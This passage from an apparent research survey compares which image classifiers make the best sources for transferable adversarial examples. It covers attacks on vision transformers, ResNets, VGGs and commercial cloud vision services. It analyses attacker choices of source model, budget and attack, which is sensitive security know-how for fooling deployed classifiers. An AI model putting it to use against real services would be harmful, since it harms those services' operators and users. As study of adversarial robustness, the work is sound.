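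Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, compared sources from the DeiT family, from DeiT-T with 5 million parameters to DeiT-B with 86 million. They used an iterative attack with momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step, and a budget of 16 brightness levels. Adversarial examples made with DeiT-B fooled both ResNet-152 and the large transformer ViT-L less often than those made with DeiT-T. The DeiT models all have twelve blocks and differ in width, so depth does not explain the decline.

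Naseer and colleagues blame the attack. An ordinary attack raises only the loss of the final answer, and so makes direct use of only the last class token. But every block produces a class token, and the head can turn any of them into a label. Write f₁, f₂, … for the blocks and g for the head. The classifier that stops after block k is

Fₖ(x) = g(fₖ(…f₂(f₁(x))))

A transformer with n blocks thus contains n classifiers, and the attacker can raise the loss of all of them at once:

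maximise J(F₁(x′), y) + J(F₂(x′), y) + … + J(Fₙ(x′), y)

In every DeiT, classifiers that stop within the first six blocks initially have close to zero accuracy, because training aligned only the last block's token with the head. Naseer and colleagues therefore trained a small extra module for each block to align its token with the head. The combined attack transferred much better, and the large transformers gained the most.

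If a different attack can recover so much from a large source, then DeiT-B's success is low because the ordinary attack exploits less of what the model has learned in common with other models, not because it has learned little in common with them. The small model is still the better choice for an attacker who uses the ordinary attack, but the larger model's disadvantage depends on the attack as well as the model.

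*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea independently on ViT-B/16, a base-sized transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Attacking all the blocks raised success against VGG-16 from 17.0% to 30.2% but lowered success against the larger transformer ViT-L/16 from 36.4% to 32.0%, so the extra classifiers don't help against every target.

In the same evaluation, which used seven sources, 18 targets and 5,000 ImageNet pictures, Yu and colleagues concluded that transferability decreases as transformers become larger. They don't specify whether "larger" refers to the source or the target. The supporting scores are in a supplement. The main results include only one size of each type of transformer as a source (ViT-B, DeiT-B and Swin-B), but the size of the target varies. The table shows their results for a forty-step attack with a budget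 of 16/255, as a percentage of the pictures that fooled the source.

| Target | Parameters (millions, rounded) | Source ResNet-50 | Source ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 22 | 3.8 | 57.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 2.3 | – |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 1.0 | 36.4 |
| DeiT-T/16 | 5 | 8.2 | 25.6 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 22 | 3.2 | 27.6 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 86 | 2.4 | 29.5 |

Adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 succeed less often with each increase in the target's size, for all nine attacks Yu and colleagues tried. Those made on ViT-B/16 succeed slightly more often as the DeiT targets get larger. DeiT-B has the same design as ViT-B, so the larger DeiT targets are also closer in design to this source. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how hard a transformer is to fool, and these figures can't show whether a larger transformer makes a worse source.

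Yu and colleagues also found that patch size mattered more than model size, especially for transfer between transformers. Attacks succeeded very often when the source and target divided the picture into patches of the same size. Patch size had no consistent effect when the target was a convolutional network. Changing the patch size from 16 to 32 pixels reduces the number of patches in a 224-pixel-wide picture from 196 to 49 but hardly changes the parameter count. In a comparison of transformer sizes that also mixes patch sizes, the two effects are easy to confuse.

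The clearest evidence about the size of a transformer source is still the DeiT comparison, which covers a single family.

*Defense That Attacks* includes 36 architectures but doesn't compare small sources with large ones. Its sources are all small members of their families: DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny. The larger models serve only as targets. With ordinary training, adversarial images from the small sources cut the larger targets' average accuracy to 32.9%, so small sources can evidently do serious damage to larger models.

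### Commercial services as targets

All these targets are research models, mostly trained on the same pictures as the sources. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* measured transfer to four commercial image-recognition services: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. The two tasks were recognising objects from ten ImageNet classes and classifying faces as male or female, the second of which Google didn't offer. Each task had 36,000 adversarial images, made by applying 180 combinations of source and attack to 200 original pictures.

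The sources were mainly ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. The team trained each depth on ordinary, augmented or adversarial images, with and without pretraining, and applied nine attacks to each network. These ResNets account for 162 of the 180 combinations of source network and attack, and the other 18 used Inception V3 and VGG-16. No architecture was consistently the best source.

A service can return several labels for one picture, and its list of labels differs from ImageNet's, so the team mapped the labels to ImageNet classes by hand. They counted a picture as misclassified if none of the service's confident labels fitted the true class. They also recorded the matching rate, how often the service gave the same wrong answer as the source model.

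The services differed greatly, though their accuracies on unmodified pictures were similar.

| Service | Misclassification rate, objects (%) | Matching rate, objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 10.0 |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 2.9 |
| AWS | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Alibaba | 6.4 | 9.7 |

The more accurate services weren't always harder to fool. Their ranking by resistance to attack also depends on the measure. Alibaba's service gave the fewest wrong answers but repeated the source's mistake almost as often as Google's. The team warns against ranking the companies by these figures, because the tests used only ten classes, hand-made label lists and confidence cut-offs that differed between services. The services have probably changed since the study appeared in 2022.

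### What the regression found about depth

To separate the effect of depth from everything else, the team fitted a linear regression, which treats each success rate as a sum:

rate = service + attack + pretraining + training data + depth + unexplained remainder

The regression estimates one term for every option. ResNet-18 is the baseline, so its depth term is zero, and the term for ResNet-34 is the average difference in misclassification rate between ResNet-34 and ResNet-18 with all else equal. For example, if a pretrained ResNet-18, trained on ordinary pictures, attacks Google's service with FGSM, the terms are about 0.234 for Google, 0.073 for FGSM and −0.018 for pretraining, so the predicted misclassification rate is 28.9%. Switching to ResNet-34 adds 0.002, which raises the predicted rate to 29.1%.

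For objects, the depth terms for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 are both 0.002, with a standard error of about 0.003. The 95% interval for each runs from roughly −0.4 to +0.8 percentage points, compared with an average misclassification rate of 14%. Taken at face value, these results make a large difference unlikely.

The team also added the groups of terms one after another to see how much of the variation in the misclassification rate each explained. The services alone explain 64.5%. Adding pretraining, training data and attacks raises the share to 89.9%, and it stays at 89.9% when depth is added.

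But the interval is probably too narrow. The regression treats the 648 results as independent observations, but they come from only 18 combinations of depth, pretraining and training data, six per depth. If the team trained one network per combination, chance differences between networks could hide a real effect of depth, or create a false one, more easily than the standard error indicates.

Depth did matter for faces. Compared with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 lowered the rate at which services labelled women as men by 0.9 percentage points, and ResNet-50 lowered it by 1.9. For men labelled as women, the drops were 0.8 and 2.0 points. The standard errors are 0.4 to 0.5 points, so the effect is clear for ResNet-50 but borderline for ResNet-34.

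These small differences matter because the attacks rarely succeeded. Combining the depth terms with the average rates for the three services gives success rates of about 6.9% for ResNet-18 and 5.0% for ResNet-50 on women's faces, and 7.7% and 5.7% on men's. ResNet-50, the deepest source, therefore succeeded about a quarter less often than ResNet-18, the shallowest.

The disadvantage of depth also varied with training. On women's faces, without pretraining, ResNet-50 did 2.3 points worse than ResNet-18 when both were trained on ordinary pictures, but about 1.2 points better when both were trained on adversarial ones. The team describes such interactions as "highly chaotic and task-specific". They are a reason to doubt that a single depth coefficient would apply to sources trained differently.

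### Pretraining at a fixed size

Pretraining improved the accuracy of every source by roughly 5% without changing its size. On objects, it lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 percentage points and raised the matching rate by 2.0. On faces, it raised both kinds of error, by 1.9 points for women and 1.3 for men.

The team argues that the results for objects contradict the idea that accurate sources transfer better because they resemble the target. Pretraining should have raised both rates if it made the sources more similar to the services, and lowered both if it made them less similar.

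But pretraining changes much more than accuracy. For the object task, the pretrained sources had been trained on all of ImageNet, and the team then adjusted only their last layer. The other sources were trained from scratch on about 4,000 pictures. The drop of 1.8 points could come entirely from that difference in training rather than from accuracy. Still, on the object task pretraining changed the outcome far more than going from 18 to 50 layers did, which is a reason to check how networks were trained before attributing a difference to their size.

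### Is there a best depth?

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* calls the effect of depth "non-monotonic" and concludes that a source of suitable depth beats both shallower and deeper ones. This conclusion comes from two additional experiments on objects. The main regression doesn't show it, because the three depths do equally well for objects and success falls with each increase in depth for faces.

In one test, the team used adversarial examples from the three ResNets to attack their own VGG-16. ResNet-34 was a better source than ResNet-18 (p = 0.028) and ResNet-50 (p = 0.035). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if depth had no effect. Both p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but a simple correction for making two comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.025, which neither meets.

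In the other, they attacked the commercial services through four pretrained VGG networks. VGG-16 raised the misclassification rate by 7.8 percentage points over VGG-11, with a standard error of 1.3, which is too large a difference to dismiss as measurement noise. VGG-13 and VGG-19 were both within 0.1 points of VGG-11. If transfer depended smoothly on depth and peaked near 16 layers, the networks with 13 and 19 layers should share some of the advantage. A jump at a single depth looks more like a peculiarity of those trained weights. Training several copies of each VGG from different random starts would test this.

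According to the slides for *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, the "sweet-spot" depth depends on the task and the target. That makes the claim hard to refute, because in any experiment some member of the family has to produce the most transferable examples.

The team presents its result as a complement to that of Demontis and colleagues, who found that simpler sources transfer better, but by "simpler" they meant that the loss varies less. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) also tested simpler sources, using ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. An adjustable setting controlled how strongly each network was biased toward simple functions. With the architecture fixed, the sources with the strongest bias produced the most effective attacks on CIFAR-10. Two ResNet-50s can therefore differ as sources even though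 they have the same number of layers.

Sources cannot keep improving as they get shallower, because a network can be too simple to learn the task. The team found that a two-layer network, as complex as any that Demontis and colleagues had used, reached only about 15% accuracy on the ten object classes, where guessing gives 10%, and considered it too simple to use as a source. ResNet-18 is far above that limit, and an attacker has no consistent reason to use a deeper source against either the commercial services or the other ImageNet targets.

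## What do comparisons of many ImageNet classifiers show?

Several surveys have compared source classifiers from many families. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven families and tested the adversarial images from each on the other 17, giving 306 pairs of source and target. The smallest and least accurate classifier is a MobileNet with 0.5 million parameters and 41.5% accuracy. The most accurate is NASNet, with 88.9 million parameters and 82.7% accuracy.

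### VGG networks as the best sources

Su and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and left out those that the source model already mislabelled. They ran FGSM and the iterative attack, the latter with budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They also ran C&W (named after Carlini and Wagner) and its relative EAD-L1, which both search for a small change that fools the source. VGG-16 and VGG-19 were clearly the best sources for every attack, targeted or untargeted.

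This result contradicts both simple rules for choosing a source, which are to pick the most accurate model or to pick a small one. The two VGGs are the largest of the 18 networks, with 138 and 144 million parameters, but only the twelfth and thirteenth most accurate, at about 71%. The first rule would have led an attacker to NASNet, and the second to a MobileNet. The largest MobileNet and Inception-v1 are within two points of the VGGs' accuracy, with at most a twentieth of the parameters, but both were worse sources, so an accuracy of about 71% does not by itself make a network a good source.

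Su and colleagues show the success rates as heatmaps and don't calculate a correlation with accuracy or size. Such a correlation would be hard to interpret because size and accuracy are themselves correlated. The rank correlation between them is 0.45 across all 18 models and 0.91 without AlexNet and the two VGGs. Among the other 15 networks, a trend with accuracy would therefore look almost the same as a trend with size.

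They attribute the VGGs' success to architecture. A VGG is a plain stack of convolutions, which newer networks also contain, but the newer networks add features that may keep their adversarial examples from transferring well outside their own family. With the iterative attack, examples transferred between different depths of ResNet, DenseNet or VGG almost 100% of the time, but often did much worse outside the family. These results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because the VGGs differ from the other networks in many ways.

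The VGGs might also have had an advantage because they are harder to fool. Su and colleagues found that more accurate networks generally give in to smaller changes. For six networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, they fitted this line to the smallest change that a targeted iterative attack needed:

smallest change per pixel = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(error rate)

The line gives 0.026 for VGG-16 and 0.011 for NASNet. An attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the source model will therefore distort a picture more when the source is VGG-16, and that extra distortion may itself improve transfer. Distortion size can't explain the results for FGSM, which changes every pixel by the same amount whatever the source.

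A smaller study, *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales, 2019), also found that the VGGs were good sources. It compared VGG-16 and VGG-19 with three Inception-type networks on about 500 pictures that all five classified correctly with high confidence. Petrov and Hospedales ran strong versions of FGSM, the iterative attack and C&W, then reduced the changes to fit various limits between 0 and 150 brightness levels out of 255. The VGGs were better sources than the Inception-type networks for all three attacks, although they are seven to nine points less accurate than Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2.

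Among the three Inception-type networks, however, the most accurate one, which was also the largest, was the best source for FGSM and C&W. So even in a set of five models, higher accuracy went with better transfer within one group but worse transfer between groups.

### Why Wu and colleagues found the opposite

In Wu and colleagues' tests, VGG networks were the worst sources of transferable adversarial examples. With the iterative attack, VGG examples fooled ResNets and DenseNets on only about 16% of images. Su and colleagues, however, found that VGG examples transferred very well to all 17 other networks, while examples from most other networks transferred well only within their own family.

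Petrov and Hospedales don't settle the disagreement, because their other networks were all of the Inception type, which Wu and colleagues didn't test. The disagreement is about transfer between VGGs on one side and ResNets and DenseNets on the other.

One obvious difference is how much the attacks could change each pixel. Wu and colleagues allowed changes of at most 15 brightness levels. The iterative attacks in Su and colleagues' heatmaps had limits of about 26, 51 and 77 levels, and the largest changes are easy to see. Even a crude attack works with enough distortion. When Petrov and Hospedales ran FGSM on an ensemble of the two VGGs, the average success rate rose from 49% at 10 levels to 90% at 70 levels, though these averages include the source networks.

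Two studies of hardened models, which are trained to withstand adversarial images, suggest that the budget can determine whether hardened or ordinary models are better sources. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* used a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet. Ordinary sources raised the error rate of ordinary targets by an average of 33 percentage points, while hardened sources raised it by only 5 to 8. *Defense That Attacks* used a budget of 16/255 and found that hardened sources were more effective than ordinary ones, reducing ordinary targets to 26.6% accuracy. The studies also used different attacks and models, so the budget may not fully explain the difference.

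But a larger budget isn't enough to explain the VGGs' success. They still led at Su and colleagues' smallest budget, 26 levels, so if the budget were the explanation, the order would have to change between 15 and 26 levels.

The studies also handled images differently. Su and colleagues compared networks with different input sizes. Because resizing weakens transfer, they cropped adversarial images for targets with smaller inputs and added a white border for targets with larger ones. A VGG takes images 224 pixels wide and an Inception-v3 normally takes 299, so a VGG's adversarial image padded for Inception-v3 would be 44% white border. If the border alone causes some mistakes, those mistakes count as transfer in the success rate.

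Petrov and Hospedales used 224-pixel pictures throughout and still found the VGGs better, so the border can't be the only reason the VGGs succeed against Inception networks. Ordinary preprocessing seems to matter less. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) used ResNet-50 to attack a range of targets with a budget of 8/255. The targets' average accuracy was 86.2% when they received the adversarial images directly and 87.8% when each target first applied its usual resizing and cropping.

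Su and colleagues' choice of pictures probably lowered the VGGs' success rates compared with NASNet's. Wu and colleagues used only pictures that every model labelled correctly, but Su and colleagues required this only of the source, so some of the target's ordinary mistakes count as successes. A less accurate source, such as a VGG, labels fewer difficult pictures correctly, so fewer remain in the test and its targets should make fewer of these mistakes.

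The choice of attack also affects transfer. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, transfer success from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 ranges from 36.5% with the basic iterative attack to 87.8% with one that looks for adversarial images that still work after further small changes. That range is wider than the one Wu and colleagues found across source models. Su and colleagues found that attacks with fewer iterations transferred better. They also note that the most transferable model family may vary with the attack, although the VGGs did best in every attack they tested.

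Finally, models with similar names differed between the two studies. Su and colleagues used a revised ResNet design, and most of their networks appear to come from TensorFlow libraries, while Wu and colleagues used networks from PyTorch. Different training recipes could change how well a network's adversarial examples transfer.

No experiment has separated these causes. The perturbation budget and the particular trained networks seem the most likely, because the choice of pictures would push the result the other way and the white border affects only some pairs. Running the same attack on both sets of VGGs, ResNets and DenseNets, with budgets of 15 and 26 levels, would show whether either is responsible. Until then, choosing a VGG is no more reliable as a general rule than choosing an accurate model or a small one.

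### Other surveys, other winners

*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared 20 convolutional networks from PyTorch's image library under 14 attack settings. Adversarial examples from AlexNet transferred best in eight settings, and those from RegNet_X_32GF, a large and much newer network, transferred worst in eight. Klause and Bunzel conclude that adversarial examples transfer better from smaller or simpler networks. VGG-11 was an exception, with the worst transfer for targeted FGSM and PGD.

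AlexNet has only eight layers, but it has 60 million parameters, about three times as many as DenseNet-201. Klause and Bunzel list DenseNet-201 among the complex networks whose adversarial examples transfer worst, so their result supports using shallow source networks more clearly than it supports using ones with few parameters.

It also conflicts with Wu and colleagues' plot, where AlexNet was almost certainly one of the two worst sources. The choice of attacks may partly explain the conflict. Several of the 14 settings use attacks, such as C&W and DeepFool, that look for a small change that is enough to fool the network. AlexNet was the hardest network to fool in Su and colleagues' tests, so these attacks would add more distortion to the images made using it.

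The AlexNet result warrants caution. Klause and Bunzel don't state the perturbation budget or which images they used. They report that C&W examples fooled other networks about 93% of the time, whereas Su and colleagues found that C&W transferred worst of their four attacks. Average success on the source network was 87%, lower than the transfer rate for most of the attacks, and it would be strange for an attack to fool other networks more often than the one it was computed on. For C&W and the attacks that need no gradients, the source networks also differed by at most ten points, so ranking first may not mean much.

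The same study offers a rough test of whether depth predicts success rates. Klause and Bunzel trained a decision tree, which predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no questions, to estimate success rates from the number of layers in each network and a measure of how similarly the two networks respond to pictures. For untargeted attacks that use the source's gradients, the tree's squared error was 34% larger than that of guessing the average every time.

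The tree did very well for C&W and for attacks that use no gradients, but this doesn't show that depth matters for them. The test set was a random fifth of the data, so the tree had probably seen the same networks in other pairs during training. Because a layer count can identify a particular network, the tree could have memorised that network's usual success rate without learning a general relation between depth and transfer.

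Li and colleagues compared more recent sources in a benchmark called TA-Bench. Ten of its 25 models serve as sources, including five convolutional networks, four transformers and one MLP-Mixer. They used 5,000 images that all the targets classified correctly, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. For attacks that modify the loss or how the gradient passes through the source, transformers were generally better sources than traditional convolutional networks.

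The four transformers, which were the better sources, are all base-sized, with roughly 86 million parameters or more. They are larger than one traditional network, ResNet-50 (about 26 million), and smaller than another, VGG-19 (about 144 million). They are more accurate than both, which agrees with the accuracy rule, but the comparison also changes the architecture and often the training.

The surveys that compare sources across families disagree about which are best:

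| Study | Source models | Budget (levels out of 255) | Best sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 6, in pairwise tests | 15 | DenseNets |
| Su and colleagues | 18 | about 26 to 77 for the iterative attack | VGG-16 and VGG-19 |
| Petrov and Hospedales | 5, plus two ensembles | up to 150 | VGG networks |
| Li and colleagues | 10 | 8 | Transformers, for one group of attacks |
| Klause and Bunzel | 20 | not stated | AlexNet, in 8 of 14 settings |

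The DenseNets in the first row are small and fairly accurate, the VGGs are very large and less accurate, and AlexNet is much less accurate than either. No rule based on accuracy or parameter count fits all five rows. The studies disagree partly because they tested different candidates, with only TA-Bench including transformers, but that can't explain why the VGGs do so well in one study and so badly in another.

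### Models of nearly equal accuracy

In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) chose 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%, so that large gaps in accuracy wouldn't affect the results. They also excluded models with extra training data, unusual image sizes or training that imitates another network. This comes close to testing whether accuracy determines how well adversarial examples transfer. If it did, they should transfer about equally well between models of equal accuracy.

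They attacked 5,000 pictures in 50 steps with a budget of 8/255. For each pair of models A and B, they used only the pictures that both classified correctly and calculated a similarity score:

S(A, B) = ln[(success from A to B + success from B to A) / 2]

Success is measured in per cent, with a small minimum value to keep the logarithm defined when nothing transfers. A score of ln 100, or about 4.6, means that every adversarial example transfers in both directions.

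The average score across the 69 models was 2.73, which corresponds to a success rate of about 15%. To see how much of this result was due to differences in design, Hwang and colleagues also compared ResNet-50 models that differed only in their training, and did the same for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. The table converts these models' average scores back into success rates.

| What differs between the two networks | ResNet-50 (%) | ViT-S (%) |
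|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights only | 69 | 67 |
| Settings such as learning rate and weight decay | 57 | 68 |
| Training method, such as augmentation or self-supervision | 26 | 31 |

Averaging logarithms gives less weight to high rates, so the ordinary averages would be somewhat higher. Adversarial examples still transfer more than four times as often between two ResNet-50s that differ only in their random initialization as between two typical models from the set of 69, even though all 69 are within four points of each other in accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how well an attack will transfer between two good models.

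The bottom row of the table is equally strong evidence that size is a poor predictor of transfer. Two ResNet-50s have the same number of parameters and layers, but a different training method cuts transfer between them from 69% to 26%. Accuracy also varies between these training methods, so it could account for part of the drop. The result also makes it more plausible that Wu et al. and Su et al. disagree partly because they used differently trained networks.

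However, accuracy hardly varies among the models in the study, so it can't explain much of the variation in transferability, even if it matters a great deal over a wider range. The study includes no models like AlexNet or LeNet, so it doesn't rule out that a source needs some minimum accuracy. Its findings apply to an attacker choosing among models after ruling out the weak ones.

An attacker also can't use the score to choose which of two models should be the source, because it is the same in both directions. In Wu and colleagues' tests, adversarial examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of pictures, while those made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 on 15.9%. The average is 37.3%, which gives a score of 3.62. Swapping the two success rates would make VGG-13 the much better source but leave the score the same. Ranking sources would require a separate success rate for each direction.

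To find out which design features mattered most, Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 components and trained a model to predict the scores from the differences between them. The basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, mattered most. The first layer, which determines how a network initially divides up a picture, was also important, as was the size of the input picture. Neither accuracy nor parameter count was among the 13 components, so this analysis can't show whether they matter more or less than architecture.

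But the groups they found by clustering the scores give some indication about size. DeiT-S and DeiT-B fall into the same group, although DeiT-B has about four times as many parameters. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 also share a group. A ViT-S with 16-pixel patches and a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches are in different groups, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that patch size matters more than model size for transfer between transformers.

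These results seem to depend little on the type of attack. On eight of the models, the scores from the original attack had a correlation of 0.98 with those from AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks that researchers often use to test robustness. Other attacks, including some designed for better transfer, gave similar results. This supports using the scores to measure similarity between models. But the scores are symmetric, so they could stay the same even if a new attack reversed which of two models was the better source.

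### Robustness is a different question

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, from November 2025, evaluated nine attacks across 181 models, but its main experiment used only 18 of them as sources. Eleven of those were ImageNet models, including eight ordinary ones. The main results give one combined figure for these eight, so they don't show whether the more accurate models were better sources.

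The study's correlations, between −0.5 and 0.5, relate white-box robustness to transfer among ten hardened CIFAR-10 models, so we can infer little from them about accuracy on ImageNet. A model can do well on ordinary pictures but badly on ones that an attacker has altered to fool it. Conversely, AlexNet was one of the least accurate networks in Su and colleagues' survey but the most robust.

The study's ImageNet results include three hardened sources, which were the least robust, the middle-ranked and the most robust of the hardened models. The figures are averages over the nine attacks at a budget of 4/255.

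| Source | Added error on ordinary targets (percentage points) | Added error on hardened targets (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Least robust hardened model | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Middle hardened model | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Most robust hardened model | 7.8 | 4.4 |

The middle model was a better source than the least robust one, but the most robust model was almost no different from the middle one. With only one model at each level, even the first gap could be due to some other feature of the models. The bigger difference is between ordinary and hardened sources, and an attacker does better with a source of the same type as the target. On average, hardened models are less accurate than ordinary ones (71.7% against 75.8% among the ImageNet targets). In a mixed set, the correlation between accuracy and transfer could therefore be positive for ordinary targets and negative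 for hardened ones, just because of how the sources were trained.

### Correlations with accuracy and size

Some studies report correlations between a source's accuracy and its success rate. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* gives Pearson coefficients for each target and perturbation budget, and compares accuracy with other properties of the source. The smoothness of the source's loss and the similarity of its gradients to the target's both correlated strongly with success, and clearly more strongly than accuracy did. But the sources were all versions of one architecture, trained differently, so the coefficients show that accuracy is a relatively poor predictor in that setting and don't carry over to a choice between a VGG, a DenseNet and a transformer.

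Most of the broad ImageNet surveys do not report a correlation coefficient for transfer against accuracy or parameter count. Su and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues print heatmaps instead. Hwang and colleagues do report a correlation of −0.32 across 2,346 pairs of models, but it is between the similarity of two models and how much combining them reduces their errors. Klause and Bunzel correlate transfer with the similarity of the two networks and find no consistent relation across architectures.

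The statistical significance of a correlation coefficient calculated from such a heatmap depends more on the number of sources than on the number of pairs. Su and colleagues have 306 pairs but only 18 values for source accuracy. With 18 independent sources, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.47 in magnitude to be significant at the usual 5% level. Several of their networks belong to the same family and behave alike, so the sources aren't independent and the real threshold is higher.

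*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) allows a better test because accuracy and size vary separately among its models. It tests 55 ImageNet models with five transfer attacks and presents the results as a heatmap. With ordinary training, its three sizes of ViT range from 21 to 290 million parameters, but their accuracies are all between 74.4% and 75.8%. Pretraining the largest one on a larger image dataset raises its accuracy from 75.2% to 85.8% without changing its size.

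Its four versions of ViT-B would be particularly useful because they have the same design and size but accuracies of 73.4%, 75.8%, 83.6% and 84.6%. The least accurate version is a hardened model, so a fair comparison would leave it out or treat it separately. Comparing the other three as sources against the same targets would show whether transfer rises with accuracy when size is fixed. Comparing the ordinarily trained models of the three sizes would show whether transfer falls with size when accuracy is nearly fixed.

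## How does the target model's own capacity change the answer?

Adversarial examples made on ResNet-18 transferred better than those made on ResNet-101 to some ImageNet classifiers and worse to others, so the best source may depend on the target. A target's capacity could matter in three ways. Large targets could be harder to fool, whatever the source. They could be easier to fool, if models that can fit more functions also have a loss that rises more steeply. Or transfer could work best when the source and target have similar capacities. The first two effects needn't change the ranking of sources, but the third would change which source an attacker should pick.

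### Six networks in both roles

Wu and colleagues used the same six ImageNet networks as sources and as targets, so their results show how each network does in both roles. The table gives averages for their iterative attack, always over the four networks from the other two families. The parameter counts and accuracies are those in PyTorch's catalogue. (The VGGs are versions with batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers.)

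| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy (%) | Success as source (%) | Others' success against it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 8.0 | 74.4 | 57.8 | 32.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 69.8 | 48.7 | 43.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 28.7 | 77.1 | 55.7 | 26.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 77.4 | 42.9 | 31.8 |
| VGG-13 | 133 | 71.6 | 16.3 | 53.6 |
| VGG-16 | 138 | 73.4 | 16.8 | 51.4 |

The rank correlation for n networks is

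ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a network's two ranks. For size and success as a source, the squared differences add up to 66, so ρ = 1 − 396/210 = −0.89. For accuracy and success they add up to 24, which gives 0.31. On these figures, a source's size predicts transfer much better than its accuracy does.

The six networks are not independent, because they come from three families of two and the two members of a family behave alike. If they were independent, a correlation as far from zero as −0.89 would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The VGGs also strongly affect the results. Without them, the correlation with size is −0.8, which would arise by chance a third of the time with only four networks, and the correlation with accuracy changes sign, to −0.4. If the VGGs had been the best sources, as they were in Su and colleagues' survey, the correlation with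 size would be about +0.5.

The averages also cover different targets, because each one leaves out the source's own family. This doesn't seem to matter for the four ResNets and DenseNets. Their order against the two VGGs, which all four attacked, is the same as in the table.

### Why the direction matters

Adversarial examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of pictures with the iterative attack and 47.6% with FGSM. In the opposite direction, the rates were 15.9% with the iterative attack and 19.1% with FGSM. To show that transfer is asymmetric, Wu and colleagues compare 58.7% with 19.1%, but those figures come from different attacks.

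A rough model separates the possible reasons for such a gap:

success from A to B = strength of A as a source + weakness of B as a target + similarity of A and B

The similarity between two networks is the same in both directions, so it cancels when one direction's attack success rate is subtracted from the other's. The difference then depends on how good each network is as a source and how easy it is to fool.

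ResNet-18 can be used to compare DenseNet-121 and VGG-13 as sources and as targets. Adversarial examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled ResNet-18 on 63.8% of pictures, and those made on VGG-13 fooled it on 26.8%, a difference of 37.0 points. Examples made on ResNet-18 fooled VGG-13 on 58.0% and DenseNet-121 on 49.2%, a difference of 8.8 points. The two differences add up to 45.8 points, close to the actual gap of 42.8 points between how often DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 and how often VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121. The gap therefore seems to arise mainly because VGG-13 is a poor source, and less because it is an easy target. This split is approximate, because if ResNet-18 resembles DenseNet-121 more than VGG-13, the first difference is too large and the second too small.

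### The smaller source's lead shrinks

The model above accounts for a match in capacity between source and target only as part of similarity. To look for a separate effect, we can check whether the lead of a family's smaller source over its larger one changes between two targets of different sizes. The table gives this lead in percentage points for the iterative attack. A negative number means the larger source did better.

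| Sources compared | Targets | Lead against the smaller target | Lead against the larger target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 | 2.3 | −7.4 |
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 | VGG-13 and VGG-16 | 16.4 | 11.7 |
| DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 | ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 | 7.5 | −3.9 |
| DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 | VGG-13 and VGG-16 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| VGG-13 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
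| VGG-13 and VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 | −0.9 | −1.5 |

In every row, the smaller source does worse relative to the larger source when the target is larger. Between the ResNets and DenseNets, the better source changes with the target's size. ResNet-18 beat ResNet-101 against DenseNet-121 (49.2% to 46.9%) but lost to it against DenseNet-161. DenseNet-121 beat DenseNet-161 against ResNet-18 (63.8% to 56.3%) but lost to it against ResNet-101 (50.7% to 54.6%).

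With 5,000 pictures, the standard error of the change from one column to the next is at most about 1.4 points. The choice of pictures could therefore explain the drops in the last three rows, but the drops of 9.7, 4.7 and 11.4 points in the first three are too large for that. However, there is only one trained network of each size, and a different ResNet-101 might have given different results.

The pattern is weaker for FGSM, a single-step attack, where the smaller source's lead narrows against the larger target but does not reverse. ResNet-18's lead over ResNet-101 narrows from 7.9 points against DenseNet-121 to 1.3 against DenseNet-161, and DenseNet-121's lead over DenseNet-161 narrows from 3.6 points against ResNet-18 to 0.6 against ResNet-101. On these targets, the smaller source always does at least as well with FGSM, but not always with the iterative attack.

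### Are larger targets harder, or just more accurate ones?

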